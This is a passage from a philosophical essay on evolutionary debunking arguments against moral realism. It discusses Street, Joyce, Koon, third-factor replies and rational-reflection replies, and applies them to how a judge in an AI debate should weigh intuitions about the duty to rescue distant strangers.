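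She might answer that people can correct for selection by reflecting on their values. Street agrees that reflection has greatly changed what people value. But people reflect on a value by testing it against others, and if selection has distorted them all, they are trying to correct distorted values with "contaminated tools".

The realist can instead say that selection favoured ancestors who could grasp evaluative truths, which Street calls the tracking account. Derek Parfit similarly wrote that selection may have favoured humans for their ability to respond to reasons, as it favoured cheetahs for their speed. On this account, parents believe they have special obligations to their children because they do have them, and ancestors who recognised this had more surviving children.

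Street replies that the tracking account is a scientific hypothesis and has to compete with others. She prefers the adaptive link account, on which evaluative judgements helped our ancestors because they connected circumstances with useful responses. They worked much as a reflex does when it pulls a hand away from a hot surface, or a Venus flytrap when it closes on an insect. Someone who feels that a favour calls for a favour in return will tend to return favours, and so benefit from cooperation, whether or not favours really do call for a return.

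She argues that the adaptive link account is simpler, because it doesn't posit independent evaluative truths, that it is clearer, and that it better explains why people make these judgements rather than others. For example, an ancestor's belief that she owed her child food helped because it led her to feed the child, and it would have done so even if it had been false.

Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, defends the tracking account and argues that the three main objections to it fail. But the account is hard to accept for realists who think moral facts have no causal effects, since such facts cannot have helped anyone survive. Klenk notes that most realists reject the account.

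### Joyce's pill

In *The Evolution of Morality*, Richard Joyce uses evolution to reach a different conclusion. Shafer-Landau describes Joyce's central thought experiment, in which a pill makes anyone who takes it believe that Napoleon lost at Waterloo and forget taking it. If a woman learns that her belief may have come from this pill, she should stop relying on it, because the pill would have made her believe that Napoleon lost even if he had won. This holds even though the belief is true and, for all she knows, such pills always produce true beliefs.

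Joyce thinks natural selection may likewise have produced moral beliefs regardless of whether they are true. He concludes that these beliefs are unjustified and that people should suspend judgement about them. Street finds it implausible that most of our evaluative judgements are mistaken, so she treats this consequence of realism as a reason to give it up. If evaluative truths depend on people's attitudes, it is no coincidence that people's judgements are often true.

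If Joyce is right, the debate judge's intuition about the walker and the drowning child gives nobody a reason to believe C, the claim that distance does not lessen the duty to save a stranger. If Street is right, a verdict for C might still be evidence of what the judge's own values imply, but not of a mind-independent fact.

Shafer-Landau objects that selection is much less like a pill than Joyce needs it to be. The pill fixes the belief completely, whereas selection at most inclines people towards certain beliefs, which they can then examine. Abolitionists in the American South before the Civil War overcame the influence of their society, and debunkers have not shown that evolutionary influences are any harder to correct. If the mere possibility that selection worked like a pill were enough to undermine moral beliefs, then the possibility that a neuroscientist is manipulating people, which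 they cannot rule out either, would undermine nearly every belief they have. Debunkers therefore need evidence that selection thoroughly shaped moral beliefs.

### How much of morality did selection shape?

Street bases her case mainly on patterns in what people value. Across cultures and periods, people tend to judge that they have reason to promote their own survival, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should repay good treatment. They could have judged that kindness calls for harm in return, or that strangers matter more than their own children, but such views are rare.

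Biologists can explain this pattern. According to the theory of kin selection, a gene can spread by making its carriers help their relatives, who are likely to carry copies of it. According to the theory of reciprocal altruism, helping someone can benefit the helper if the recipient is likely to help in return. Street also points out that chimpanzees seem inclined to help others that have groomed them or shared food with them, though she says such claims need more thorough testing.

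Street thinks selection acted directly on tendencies simpler than moral judgements, namely tendencies to feel that a situation calls for some response, such as a bird's urge to feed its chicks. She does not think people inherit moral judgements themselves. Whether someone accepts that "one ought to help those who help you" probably depends much more on culture and upbringing than on genes. But the simpler tendencies influence the judgements people form using language and reflection. If humans had evolved more like lions, men might often have felt called upon to kill other men's children, and Street expects that human morality would have differed accordingly.

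Street admits that her evolutionary claims are speculative, and argues only about what would follow if they are roughly right. Shafer-Landau thinks the evidence for such claims is thin. Debunkers begin with beliefs people hold today and infer their prehistoric causes, but a belief's usefulness does not show that people hold it because it was useful. He adds that evolutionary influences have been fairly uniform across the species, while moral beliefs vary a great deal, so selection cannot be the whole explanation.

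It also matters which part of moral thinking selection is supposed to have shaped. *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking* (Koon, 2021) discusses Edouard Machery and Ron Mallon's assessment of the evidence. They find it fairly uncontroversial that selection shaped some components of moral thinking, such as certain emotions, and they see a fair amount of evidence that a general capacity to think about rules and obligations is an adaptation. They are more doubtful that a capacity for specifically moral thought is an adaptation, and they believe debunkers need this claim.

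Koon disagrees. Nearly all of ethics depends on two ideas, that other people's lives matter and that people sometimes ought to act against their own interests. He thinks that if selection inclined people to accept these ideas simply because doing so encouraged cooperation, that would be enough to put the rest of ethics in doubt. But almost nothing follows from the two ideas about how much anyone owes a stranger, and people who accept both still disagree about C. So explaining why humans have a morality at all does not yet explain why a judge accepts or rejects C.

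### The judge and the distant stranger

Suppose the judge, despite her verdict for C, feels less concern for the child drowning on another continent than for the one in the pond. Evolution could plausibly explain this. Our ancestors could only help people within reach, and those people were more likely to be relatives or to return the favour. Our ancestors would have gained little from worrying just as much about unseen strangers. This explanation works equally well whether or not distance lessens the duty to help. If it is correct, the judge's weaker concern is not evidence that Bob, who argued against C, was right.

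But the evidence for this evolutionary explanation is indirect. Street's example contrasts people's own children with strangers, whereas both children in the debate are strangers. The judge may care less about distant people because she only sees them on a screen, or because she grew up hearing that charity begins at home. To separate these explanations, researchers could ask people from very different societies about cases like Alice's, where a button is certain to save the distant child. If concern still weakened with distance in all of these societies, upbringing would be a less likely explanation.

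The judge's verdict goes against her tendency to care less about distant people, which may help the realist. Shafer-Landau lists concern for distant peoples among the moral beliefs that look "anything but adaptive", along with kindness to small animals and concern for future generations. If selection did not produce these beliefs, a realist could use them to check other moral beliefs that selection may have distorted.

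Debunkers can reply that selection produced these moral beliefs indirectly, by favouring a capacity for sympathy that was useful within small groups. That would fit the debate about distance quite well. The judge felt sympathy for a child in a nearby pond, and Alice's argument extended it to a child on another continent. Shafer-Landau grants that some explanations of this kind may be right, but says debunkers must provide them. If they only insist that every moral belief has some evolutionary origin, their claim may become untestable.

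A debunker can attribute a verdict for C to evolved sympathy, and a verdict against C to the advantages of helping relatives and neighbours. Since evolution could explain either verdict, the fact that it could explain the one the judge gave is little evidence that it does.

### Does evolution do any work in the argument?

Klenk thinks the reliability challenge needs no premise about evolution and argues that adding one would not strengthen it. A realist can accept that causes unconnected with the moral truth have influenced all our moral beliefs and still think that people grasp some moral truths non-causally, perhaps through rational intuition.

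Klenk imagines a man who comes to believe that eating animals is wrong because the cover of Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* moved him. That seems a poor basis for the belief, but it no longer discredits the belief if the man also studied the book and gained insight into animal ethics from it. To rule out such insight, a debunker must argue that people cannot have insight into causally inert facts. This is the reliability challenge again, and if it succeeds, the debunker no longer needs to appeal to evolution.

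A debunker might instead try to show from examples that selection leads people to false moral beliefs. A driver can discover that engine heat distorts her car's thermometer if it shows 7 degrees when the temperature is really −5. Similarly, the debunker could cite a xenophobe's belief that people must kill all outsiders, which may have evolutionary roots and is certainly false. But Klenk points out that she has to rely on a moral belief to call it false. If her argument undermines all moral beliefs, it undermines that one too, and if it spares some, she has not debunked morality as a whole.

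Koon still thinks that origins matter, and imagines aliens who feel strongly obliged to stay out of certain forests, which they call forbidden zones, but cannot say why. Visiting scientists find underground lead there and infer that it was once radioactive thorium. They conjecture that selection favoured aliens who stayed away, because the radiation caused heritable mutations in those who entered. Koon argues that the aliens should stop believing in their obligation once they hear this. Klenk could reply that the aliens never had a good account of how they knew the forests were forbidden, and that the scientists only pointed this out. But the aliens do seem to have learned something new that counts against their belief.

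Koon argues that something adapted for one task is usually bad at most others. The heart, for example, pumps blood well but is no use for arithmetic. Selection favoured eyes that gave our ancestors accurate information about their surroundings, so the evolution of eyesight is a reason to trust it. But according to most accounts, selection shaped moral thinking to help people cooperate. Koon takes this as evidence that moral thinking is bad at finding mind-independent moral truths.

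He accepts that the argument might fail if moral beliefs came from a general reasoning ability that selection had not shaped for any particular subject. The reliability challenge would remain, because moral facts would still have no causal effects. So evolution adds an argument that, unlike the original challenge, depends on what biologists discover. Evolution may also change how an observer sees the verdict on distance. The reliability challenge left her with no reason to expect fewer verdicts for C if C is false, but a well-supported evolutionary explanation of the judge's intuition would give her a reason to expect just as many.

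### Vavova's objection and the roulette wheel

The philosopher Katia Vavova argues that debunkers cannot show that our moral beliefs are probably mistaken without assuming something about morality. They would have to compare the beliefs that selection favoured with the true ones, which they cannot do if they can assume nothing about which moral beliefs are true. If they may assume that survival is good and pain is bad, the beliefs that selection favoured overlap with the true ones, and selection seems to have served us fairly well.

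A debunker could demand that people prove that their moral judgments are reliable without using any moral beliefs. Vavova replies that nobody could meet such a demand in any subject. A person cannot show that she is good at dealing with the objects around her without assuming anything about them. The demand would therefore threaten all belief, not just moral belief.

Koon (2024), in *Recalibrating Evolutionary Debunking*, answers that people can learn that they are unreliable about a subject they know nothing about. In an example from his earlier paper, a physicist tells Pete that a clicking box detects "morphic resonance fields", which Pete has never heard of. Pete then calls the number on the box and learns that it is a metronome that its makers threw out because it could not keep time.

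Pete should stop trusting the box, even though he still has no idea what morphic resonance fields are or whether they exist.

Koon also compares evolution to roulette. Suppose each pocket of a wheel stands for a different set of beliefs about some subject, and the sets largely contradict one another. Most of the sets must then contain many false beliefs. Anyone who learns that a spin of this wheel determined her beliefs has good reason to distrust them.

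Koon argues that evolution resembles the wheel because small differences in starting conditions could easily have given humans very different moral instincts. He gives the example of chimpanzees and bonobos, which share 99.6% of their genes. Chimpanzees are violent and male-dominated, while bonobos are far more peaceful and are led by coalitions of females. The primatologist Richard Wrangham traces this difference to gorillas, which competed with chimpanzees for food north of the Congo River but were absent from the south bank, where bonobos evolved.

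Vavova agrees that people should distrust beliefs about American history that they got from a roulette wheel, because they know that where the ball lands has nothing to do with who was president in 1880. But she denies that anyone can know that natural selection is unconnected with moral truth without assuming something about morality. Koon replies that the contradictions between the possible sets of beliefs are enough.

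The comparison works better for some intuitions than for others. Koon grants that selection would have favoured an aversion to one's own pain, and mothers' affection for their children, in almost any conditions. Apes differ much more in how they treat others of their species, so human attitudes to strangers, which the judge relies on, are more likely to have depended on chance. However, chimpanzees and bonobos only show how easily behaviour can change, which leaves open how easily considered moral beliefs can. Humans with somewhat different instincts might still have reasoned their way to some of the same principles.

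The argument from contradiction is also weaker for a single claim such as C. The judge can only accept or reject C, and knowing that one of these answers is false does not make hers more likely to be the false one. Suppose that chance events in evolution made it 70% likely that humans would have instincts favouring C, whether or not C is true. A verdict that only reflects those instincts then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it gives the observer no reason to think the judge is right or wrong.

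Vavova would ask how anyone knows the probability is the same either way, but an observer undecided about C can equally ask the realist how anyone knows it differs.

### Judging one's own reliability

Koon's reply to Vavova relies on a view about higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how well a person can judge a subject rather than about the subject itself. Koon gives the example of a man whose colleague has put a drug in his coffee that makes half the people who take it hallucinate geese. Driving home, the man sees three geese in a field. He cannot reasonably use the geese as proof that he isn't hallucinating. He has to estimate his reliability from other evidence, such as how often the drug causes hallucinations, and that estimate is too low to justify believing the geese are there.

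Koon thinks the same rule applies to a realist who argues that because cooperation is morally good, a capacity that evolved for cooperation is likely to find moral truths. The realist's belief that cooperation is good comes from her moral intuitions, whose reliability is in question.

He denies that this leads to doubt about everything. It would if people needed independent evidence that their senses are reliable, because they cannot check all their senses without relying on at least one of them. Under his rule, people should give up a belief only when the independent evidence, on balance, suggests that its source is unreliable. He sees no such evidence against the senses.

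Shafer-Landau thinks that this treats perception too generously. Our belief that accurate eyesight helped our ancestors survive already relies on some perceptual beliefs, for example about predators and cliffs. He argues that if we may use some perceptual beliefs to vindicate perception, we may use some moral beliefs to vindicate moral intuition. Koon can answer that we can set aside our moral beliefs and still have all of biology, including whatever evidence it provides against moral intuition, whereas setting aside our perceptual beliefs would leave us with no biology and so no biological evidence against perception.

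Some critics say that debunking arguments undermine themselves, since natural selection may also have shaped the standards of evidence that debunkers rely on. Koon replies that scientists know very little about how those standards evolved. He also imagines a drug that impairs both moral judgement and judgement about evidence. Someone who learns that they have taken it should distrust both, and their doubts about evidence do not restore their confidence in their moral beliefs.

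Koon considers the demand for independent evidence the least secure part of his argument. Thomas Kelly argues instead that people should weigh all their evidence together, including the evidence under suspicion. On that view, someone might reasonably be more certain that torturing children is wrong than of any theory about the origins of morality. The judge could perhaps say the same of her belief that the walker must save the drowning child, but less easily of C, which she accepted only after Alice had argued for it.

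## Can a third factor link intuitions to moral facts?

Some realists accept the debunkers' evolutionary explanation of the judge's intuitions and use it to answer the reliability challenge. They argue that whatever caused the judge's intuition may also have made it true. If so, she could be right about what the walker owes the drowning child, and not just by luck, even though the moral fact had no effect on her.

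### One source for the belief and the truth

A falling barometer often precedes a storm because a drop in air pressure causes both. Neither causes the other. According to the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2010), Enoch wants a similar explanation for ethics. One set of facts can match another because one constitutes the other, because one causes the other, or because a third thing explains both. Enoch's realism rules out the first two options, so he takes the third.

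In a third-factor explanation, a natural fact both causes people to hold a moral belief and makes that belief true. Schechter calls the first link causal and the second constitutive. If a punch is wrong because it hurts, the pain is part of what its wrongness consists in, rather than an earlier event that causes the wrongness.

This is compatible with moral facts being causally inert, because something can make a fact true even if that fact has no effects. Lutz notes that Erik Wielenberg, another realist, calls this "making" relation a kind of causation, while other realists describe it differently. On either view, natural facts determine the moral facts, and not the reverse.

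Biologists and psychologists can study the causal link. The constitutive link needs a bridge principle, a claim such as "suffering is bad" that links natural facts to a moral conclusion. Biologists can find out whether selection gave people an aversion to suffering, but not whether suffering is bad. Enoch, Wielenberg and Knut Olav Skarsaune each propose a different factor and rely on a different bridge principle.

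### Enoch on survival

Klenk (2017), in *Can Moral Realists Deflect Defeat due to Evolutionary Explanations of Morality?*, quotes Enoch's bridge principle that "survival or reproductive success is at least somewhat good". Selection favoured ancestors who did what helped them survive, partly by inclining them to believe that such behaviour was good. If survival is good, behaviour that promotes it is usually good too, so those beliefs tend to be true.

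*Against Minimalist Responses to Moral Debunking Arguments* (Korman and Locke, 2020) criticises this strategy but also gives a clear example of it. The example concerns parents who believe that it is good to feed their children.

1. The moral step: survival is good, and feeding children helps them survive. Feeding them could not easily have failed to do so, so it could not easily have failed to be good.
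2. The biological step: parents who believe that feeding their children is good tend to feed them, and the children live long enough to reproduce. Selection was therefore bound to favour the belief.
3. The conclusion: the parents could not easily have been wrong, so their belief is modally safe.

Unlike the tracking account, this explanation does not require that our ancestors could detect goodness. Parents would have benefited from the belief even if survival were worthless. The belief would then have been just as common but false, so the explanation depends heavily on the moral step.

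Schechter thinks third-factor explanations are the most plausible direct answer to the reliability challenge, though he calls Enoch's a toy version. He worries that Enoch's version may not explain why what selection promotes happens to be good. Enoch replaces many coincidences, one for each true belief, with a single one. That is an improvement, but a critic can still ask for an explanation of the remaining coincidence.

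### Wielenberg on rights

Wielenberg's third factor is a set of cognitive faculties, such as reason. According to Moral Apologetics' *Wielenberg on Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, he holds that selection favoured these faculties because they helped those who had them. He adds a moral principle on which he finds "wide agreement", that if there are any rights at all, any being with certain cognitive faculties is guaranteed to have them. Richard Carrier, a hostile critic, quotes a fuller statement in which Wielenberg says that any being that can reason, suffer, be happy, tell right from wrong, choose between them and set itself goals necessarily has certain rights, including a right to life.

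A person must be able to reason and to think about right and wrong in order to believe that she has rights, so these faculties help to explain her belief. If Wielenberg's principle is true, they also help to give her those rights. Similarly, someone who says in English "I can speak English" is right, because the ability she needs to make the claim also makes it true.

But the faculties that let people believe in rights also let them deny rights. Slaveholders claimed rights for themselves and denied them to people with the same faculties. So the realist also has to explain why people tend to ascribe rights correctly. Part of the answer might again be biological, since ancestors who thought that others had no right to kill or rob them may have defended themselves better. That would help explain why people claim rights for themselves, but it would be a weaker explanation of why they grant rights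 to strangers.

### Skarsaune on pleasure and pain

In *Darwin and Moral Realism*, Skarsaune uses the bridge principle that pleasure is usually good and pain is usually bad, which he calls P. He means that pleasure is good for the person who feels it. If an event would cause someone pain, that person has a reason to prevent it, but P does not imply that anyone else does.

The biological step is that ancestors who took pleasure in nutritious food, sex, their children's welfare and their standing in the group pursued them more energetically and left more descendants. People also tend to judge that the things they enjoy are good. So selection made the things that helped ancestors reproduce pleasant, which led people to value them. If P is true, most of those things really are good for the people who value them, because the things are pleasant.

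Skarsaune says that selection created the value and the attitude at the same time. If humans had evolved to enjoy eating grass, they would have thought that eating grass was good, and by P it would have been good for them. This gives realists a partial answer to Street, who argued that selection could have led us to the true values only by luck, given how many sets of values are possible. If each species' beliefs are only about what is good for its own members, grass-eaters and humans can have different beliefs about eating grass and both be right.

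Street would object that a realist cannot let values depend on feelings such as pleasure. Skarsaune replies that realists such as Thomas Nagel and Derek Parfit never denied this kind of dependence. In his view, P itself has to be independent of people's beliefs.

Skarsaune does not assert that P is true. He argues that if P is true, selection has pushed our evaluative beliefs towards the truth in the areas where its influence was strongest. If P is false, many of our evaluative beliefs are probably false too. He does not find this far-fetched, since people who are wrong about whether pain is bad could easily be wrong about most other values.

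### How much depends on the bridge principle?

A little probability shows what these explanations achieve. Let M be the bridge principle and let R be the claim that people's moral beliefs are mostly true. Taking the biology for granted,

P(R) = P(R | M) P(M) + P(R | not M) P(not M).

Suppose a third-factor explanation makes the probability of R 0.9 if survival is good (M), and that the probability of R is only 0.1 if survival isn't good. A realist who is 95% sure of M should then give R a probability of (0.95 × 0.9) + (0.05 × 0.1) = 0.86. Someone who has set aside all her moral beliefs, and gives M a probability of only 0.2, should give R a probability of (0.2 × 0.9) + (0.8 × 0.1) = 0.26.

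The two disagree only about how confident anyone may be in M when the reliability of moral beliefs is in question. They can agree about the biology and both conditional probabilities.

### Does the moral assumption beg the question?

Street and several other philosophers object that third-factor explanations beg the question. People believe that survival is good because it seems good to them, and natural selection would have made it seem good whether or not it was. The realist is therefore using one of the suspect beliefs to defend the others. Koon thinks that the evolutionary evidence requires us to set our moral intuitions aside, and that anyone who does so has no more reason to connect moral goodness with survival and well-being than with death and misery.

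Korman and Locke write in *Evolutionary Debunking and Moral Relativism* that third-factor theorists "seem to unabashedly beg the question", and that relativists who answer the debunker do no better. But in *Against Minimalist Responses* they conclude that the charge of begging the question is misguided, because each way of making it precise leads to scepticism about much more than morality.

The charge might be that the realist treats something her opponent disputes as evidence. But if that were always illegitimate, meeting one determined sceptic about the external world would make all of a person's beliefs unjustified.

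Or the charge might be that she relies on her moral intuition without independent evidence that it is reliable. If every source of belief needed such evidence, the evidence would have to come from another source, which would need evidence too. Korman and Locke conclude that people must be entitled by default to trust some sources. Perception and memory are plausible examples, and Korman and Locke see no good reason to exclude moral intuition.

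Finally, her reasoning might seem circular, since she uses moral beliefs to show that moral beliefs are reliable. But scientists who explain how eyesight works have to use their eyes. Klenk gives the example of someone who doubts their mathematical beliefs and checks one by calculating the forty-second decimal place of pi, which takes more mathematics.

Koon can accept most of this, because he doesn't object to trusting a source until there is independent evidence against it, such as the evolutionary evidence about morality. The main question is therefore whether learning where our moral beliefs came from removes our default entitlement to them.

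Korman and Locke believe it can, though for a different reason. They imagine someone who consults a magic 8-ball, a toy that gives answers when shaken, to find out who has a crush on her. She later realises that the facts about who likes her never influenced the toy's answers. She should clearly give up the beliefs she got from it. One explanation is that her discovery gives her reason to think those beliefs are unreliable or not modally safe. If that is the only way such a discovery can undermine a belief, a realist can reply that moral beliefs are different, because a third factor makes them safe.

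Korman and Locke think that if someone accepts that the facts in some domain neither explain her beliefs about it nor are explained by them, this directly undermines those beliefs. She should then stop relying on them, including any she might have used to show that the rest are safe. A realist who accepts this about morality can no longer rely on the claim that survival is good. Korman and Locke conclude that realists need an account on which moral facts explain moral beliefs, not that the debunkers are right. Their conclusion is close to Lutz's view and opposed to Clarke-Doane's.

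Such a principle must allow for knowledge of the future, for example that a pot of water on a hot stove will boil. Korman and Locke can reply that a belief needs a connection only to the sort of fact it is about, and people have seen water boil before. On their view, no moral fact of any sort has ever explained an inert realist's moral beliefs, and a third factor does not change that. *An Occasionalist Response to Korman and Locke* argues that their main principle is implausible on one reading and harmless to realists on another. It defends the realist with a third-factor account that it considers more useful for this purpose than Enoch's.

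### Moon's pills and Klenk's reply

The philosopher Andrew Moon tried to say when someone may use a belief to defend the faculty that produced it. Klenk's detailed account of Moon's argument begins with a pill called XX, which leaves 95% of the people who take it unable to think reliably. Someone who takes XX and knows what it does should doubt his own thinking. But suppose a trustworthy scientist had told him beforehand that he was one of the 5% who are immune. Moon thinks he then never acquires a reason for doubt, even though he has to use his own mind to remember what the scientist said.

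In Moon's terms, the man's belief that he is immune is a "defeater-deflector", which stops other information from undermining his trust in his mind. Klenk takes Moon to require that the person formed the deflecting belief before receiving the potentially damaging information, and that he still has it in mind or can recall it. A realist may meet both conditions if she believed that survival is good before she heard about evolution, and still remembers believing it.

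Moon says he does not know whether realists are in this position. He contrasts it with a case where nothing deflects the doubt. A diner forms beliefs about the colours of the walls and bowls in an unfamiliar room. A reliable friend then tells her that her dinner contained a different pill, YY, which ruins most people's colour vision. She has no earlier assurance that she is immune, and she cannot check her colour vision by looking at the bowls again.

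Klenk objects first that the man who took XX cannot trust his memory of the scientist. Suppose Anton is immune and Bert is not, and both vividly remember a scientist telling them they were immune. Bert's memory is false, but it seems just as real to him as Anton's does to Anton. Only an outsider can tell which of them is right. Klenk concludes that Moon's solution works only if facts a person cannot access can determine whether his belief survives.

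Klenk then argues from three features of the pill cases that the solution does not help the moral realist, even if it works for pills.

The scientist who vouches for the man has not taken XX. Klenk gives the similar example of the miracle berry, a fruit that makes sour food taste sweet. Someone who has just eaten one cannot tell lemon powder from sugar by taste, but a friend who has not eaten one can say which it is. The reliability challenge applies to everyone's moral thinking, so no one is in the friend's position. A realist might point to moral experts, but would then have to explain why they are reliable.

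The man also received his assurance before he took the pill. That matters, just as it matters whether someone signed a contract before or after getting drunk. But there was no earlier time when people's moral beliefs were free of selection's influence. It had affected the realist's belief that survival is good long before she heard of Darwin.

Finally, some damage is limited to one source of belief. YY affects colour vision but leaves memory and hearing intact, so a diner who remembers being told she was immune could rely on that memory. Similarly, someone who learned everything she knows about witches from the *Malleus Maleficarum*, a manual for witch-hunters from 1486, can correct her beliefs by asking a historian. Klenk thinks this gives realists their best chance. They would need a source of information that shows whether moral thinking is reliable without itself depending on moral thinking.

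He considers whether biology could be that source. Biologists can argue that beliefs about predators had to be mostly true to be useful. The same argument does not work for morality, because caring for one's children was useful whether or not the belief that one ought to do so was true. He concludes that realists do not meet Moon's conditions.

Klenk assumes that evolution would undermine all moral beliefs unless something prevented this. Realists can reject that assumption. Cuneo (2018), in *The Evolutionary Challenge to Knowing Moral Reasons*, holds that debunkers need an ambitious claim about how far selection shaped moral thinking, and that realists can plausibly deny it. He also argues that third-factor views face various objections. He grants that realists who deny the ambitious claim must still explain what links moral judgements to moral facts.

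### Moral truths that belong to moral concepts

Cuneo and Shafer-Landau propose another kind of link, which Schechter discusses. They claim that some moral truths are conceptual, meaning that anyone whose beliefs depart too far from them is no longer thinking about morality. If a tribe had a word that its members applied to kindness and never to cruelty, it would be odd to translate it as "wrong" and report that they have strange views about wrongness, however sternly they said it. If this is right, anyone who has moral beliefs cannot be completely mistaken about morality.

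Unlike a third factor, this link does not depend on biology. If "suffering is bad" turned out to be a conceptual truth, the link might also supply what the third factors lack.

Schechter raises three problems. First, people could respect the limits set by their concepts and still be wrong about a great deal, so their reliability within those limits would remain unexplained. Second, the proposal does not explain why humans ended up with moral concepts that fit the genuine moral properties. They might have had slightly different, "schmoral" concepts and been just as confident in their schmoral truths. Third, the proposal does not seem to extend to the general question of what one ought to do, because few answers to that question follow from the concepts in it. Someone could grant that leaving a child to drown is wrong by definition and still ask whether to do what is wrong.

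The first problem matters most for a debate. Conceptual truths would rule out a debater's claim that the walker has no reason at all to save the child, but they do not obviously rule out Bob's view that a duty weakens with distance, since Bob knows what a duty is.

### Which end-point judgements could a third factor support?

If the objections fail and a third factor explains why people are usually right that pain is bad, the benefit to AI debate depends on where the debate ends.

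Two debaters, Alice and Bob, might disagree about which of two methods a doctor should use to set a broken wrist. The methods cost the same and heal the bones equally well. Alice says the first hurts less, and Bob disputes it. The judge checks the records of what earlier patients reported, which favour Alice. The only question left is whether more pain is worse for the patient, and the judge answers that it is. Skarsaune's explanation covers this last judgement. Natural selection made pain unpleasant to the judge and so led her to think it bad, and if P is true, she is right.

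The verdict is then evidence about which method is better for the patient, even on the realist reading. If the first method had hurt more, the records would probably have shown it and Bob would probably have won. But the debate was useful because of the records. Bob never denied that pain is bad, and few debaters would. People seldom dispute the judgements that third factors support best.

Comparing one good with another is harder. Suppose a drug would give a dying patient two more months of life, with constant pain. Enoch's principle that survival is at least somewhat good favours the drug, while Skarsaune's principle that pain is usually bad counts against it. A judge can accept both principles and still not know what to decide, because they don't determine how much pain two months of life are worth.

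Selection has certainly influenced how much pain animals will bear to stay alive. A realist could add a bridge principle that the trade-off selection favoured is the correct one. But what selection favours depends on reproduction, so the principle might have implications that few realists would want to defend, such as that an old woman's survival is worth less pain than a young woman's because the old woman will have no more children.

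### The child on another continent

Alice and Bob's earlier debate was about C, the claim that distance does not lessen the duty to save a stranger. In Alice's example, a woman watching on a screen could save a child drowning on another continent for the price of a pair of shoes.

Enoch's principle implies that it is good if the distant child survives and good if the child in the pond does. Bob agrees. He claims only that the woman's duty to the distant child is weaker than a bystander's duty to the child in the pond. So even if a third factor fully vindicates the judge's belief that survival is good, this gives her no reason to favour either debater. The belief is equally likely to be true whether C is true or false, so its likelihood ratio is 1.

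Skarsaune's principle is even less informative about the case, because it concerns whether a feeling is good or bad for the person who has it. If drowning hurts, the child has a reason to avoid it. For P to bear on what the woman should do, the realist must add that one person's pain gives other people a reason to prevent it. Skarsaune treats that as a separate claim. Even if that claim is true, the reason may be weaker for someone thousands of kilometres away.

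Wielenberg's principle looks more promising for Alice, since a child has the same faculties on either continent and therefore the same rights. But a right to life may only be a right not to be killed. The woman who keeps her money does not kill the child, so Alice would still have to show that the right includes a right to rescue, and that it is equally strong at any distance. The principle also does not settle whether some of those who might need rescue have rights. A two-year-old can suffer but cannot yet tell right from wrong, so she does not meet the condition in the passage that Carrier quotes. Wielenberg may well think that toddlers have rights, but that passage does not explain why.

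Skarsaune accepts that selection influenced some attitudes to other people by means other than pleasure and pain. He takes three examples from Street: the tendencies to repay good with good and ill with ill, to admire altruism, and to treat outsiders worse than members of one's own group. He allows that selection may have led people away from the truth in these areas, but this does not trouble him much, because people can resist these tendencies. The first is contrary to Christian ethics, some followers of Nietzsche reject the second, and most people he knows reject the third.

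That may be enough to save realists from the conclusion that most of their evaluative beliefs are false. It does not help with C, because Alice and Bob disagree about exactly this part of morality. People's ability to resist favouring insiders does not show that they are right to do so, just as resistance to admiring altruism does not show that altruism is not admirable.

A realist could look for a third factor that covers duties to people outside the family, and Korman and Locke mention versions based on the value of cooperation that could do this. Selection favoured beliefs that helped our ancestors cooperate, and if cooperation is good, those beliefs tend to be true. But our ancestors cooperated with people they met. The child on the screen will never meet the woman or do anything for her in return, so the principle that cooperation is good does not clearly apply.

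The realist could strengthen the principle to say that helping anyone in need is good, and equally important at any distance. This would settle the debate in Alice's favor, but only because the principle already entails C. An observer who gives C a probability of 0.5 cannot give the principle a higher one. The biological explanation would also no longer fit, since our ancestors faced little selection pressure to care about people they would never meet.

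Bob could use the same method. He could propose that loyalty to those nearby is good, so selection led people towards the truth when it favoured such loyalty and made them care less about distant strangers. His biological story is at least as plausible as Alice's. The judge would have to decide whether distance matters morally before choosing between the two explanations.

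## Can argument correct intuitions that evolution has shaped?

A realist can say that the arguments in a debate appeal to reason. If reason can find moral truths that made no difference to our ancestors' survival, a good debate might correct the judge's evolved reactions, including how she feels about distance. Evolutionary stories alone may not correct them, because Alice and Bob can each tell one that favours their own side.

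### Reason as a separate route to moral truth

Realists who give this reply usually compare ethics to higher mathematics. Our ancestors needed to count and draw inferences to survive. They didn't need calculus, but the same abilities later allowed people to discover it. Thomas Nagel argued in the 1970s that ethics, like mathematics, is an inquiry with its own standards of criticism, and that biologists cannot settle its questions from outside. *Evolution and Impartiality* (Kahane 2014) attributes to Derek Parfit the related argument that even if selection pushed people to believe that pain is bad, reason may support the belief independently.

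William FitzPatrick has developed the reply furthest. McKay (2023), in *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?*, quotes him at length but rejects the reply. FitzPatrick calls moral reflection autonomous when it follows the standards of a developed method of inquiry and when natural selection does not control its content. He gives the example of people who condemn the Taliban's treatment of girls and say it is cruel and demeaning and deprives girls of central human goods. FitzPatrick thinks that people with moral competence believe the treatment is wrong because they grasp that these features make it wrong. A realist who thinks moral facts are causally inert has to add that this grasp is not a causal process, as she presumably would say about grasping mathematical facts.

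Debunkers accept that people reason about morality, but disagree with FitzPatrick about how much selection explains. Nearly every justified belief depends partly on something unconnected with its truth. In McKay's example, someone believes that a table is red partly because the lights are on. The lights would be on whatever colour the table was, but the belief is still justified because eyesight responds to colour. So debunkers must show not just that selection influenced moral beliefs, but that it prevented anything else from guiding them towards the truth. FitzPatrick denies that selection had this effect.

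### Where the reasoning starts

McKay replies that moral reasoning needs a starting point, because nobody can ask whether an act is wrong without some idea of what makes acts wrong. That idea may come from earlier reflection, but the earlier reflection also needed a starting point, and to avoid a regress the process must eventually start from intuition. By intuition McKay means people's tendencies to form concepts such as "good" and "guilty" and to apply them to some acts and people but not others. Debunkers think natural selection shaped these tendencies, so for McKay, as for Street, moral reflection works with "contaminated tools".

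McKay imagines a scientist whose assistants bring him inaccurate data. One of them says that careful reflection will lead him to the right conclusions anyway, which it obviously won't. The scientist might correct the data using what he knows from other experiments, but McKay thinks ethics has no other source to check against. FitzPatrick objects that this assumes our moral beliefs are mostly wrong. McKay answers that he assumes only that the starting points are probably misleading, and infers that the beliefs people derive from them probably are too.

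FitzPatrick suggests that emotional experience, with the right training, could make people aware of moral properties. But emotions evolved, and people need some moral knowledge to tell which training is right. Perhaps people could instead use a mature moral theory to correct their early intuitions, as physicists have corrected common-sense ideas about motion. McKay accepts that this may be possible. However, the mature theory still rests on the intuitions it corrects, so people can become less dependent on their evolved intuitions but not fully independent of them.

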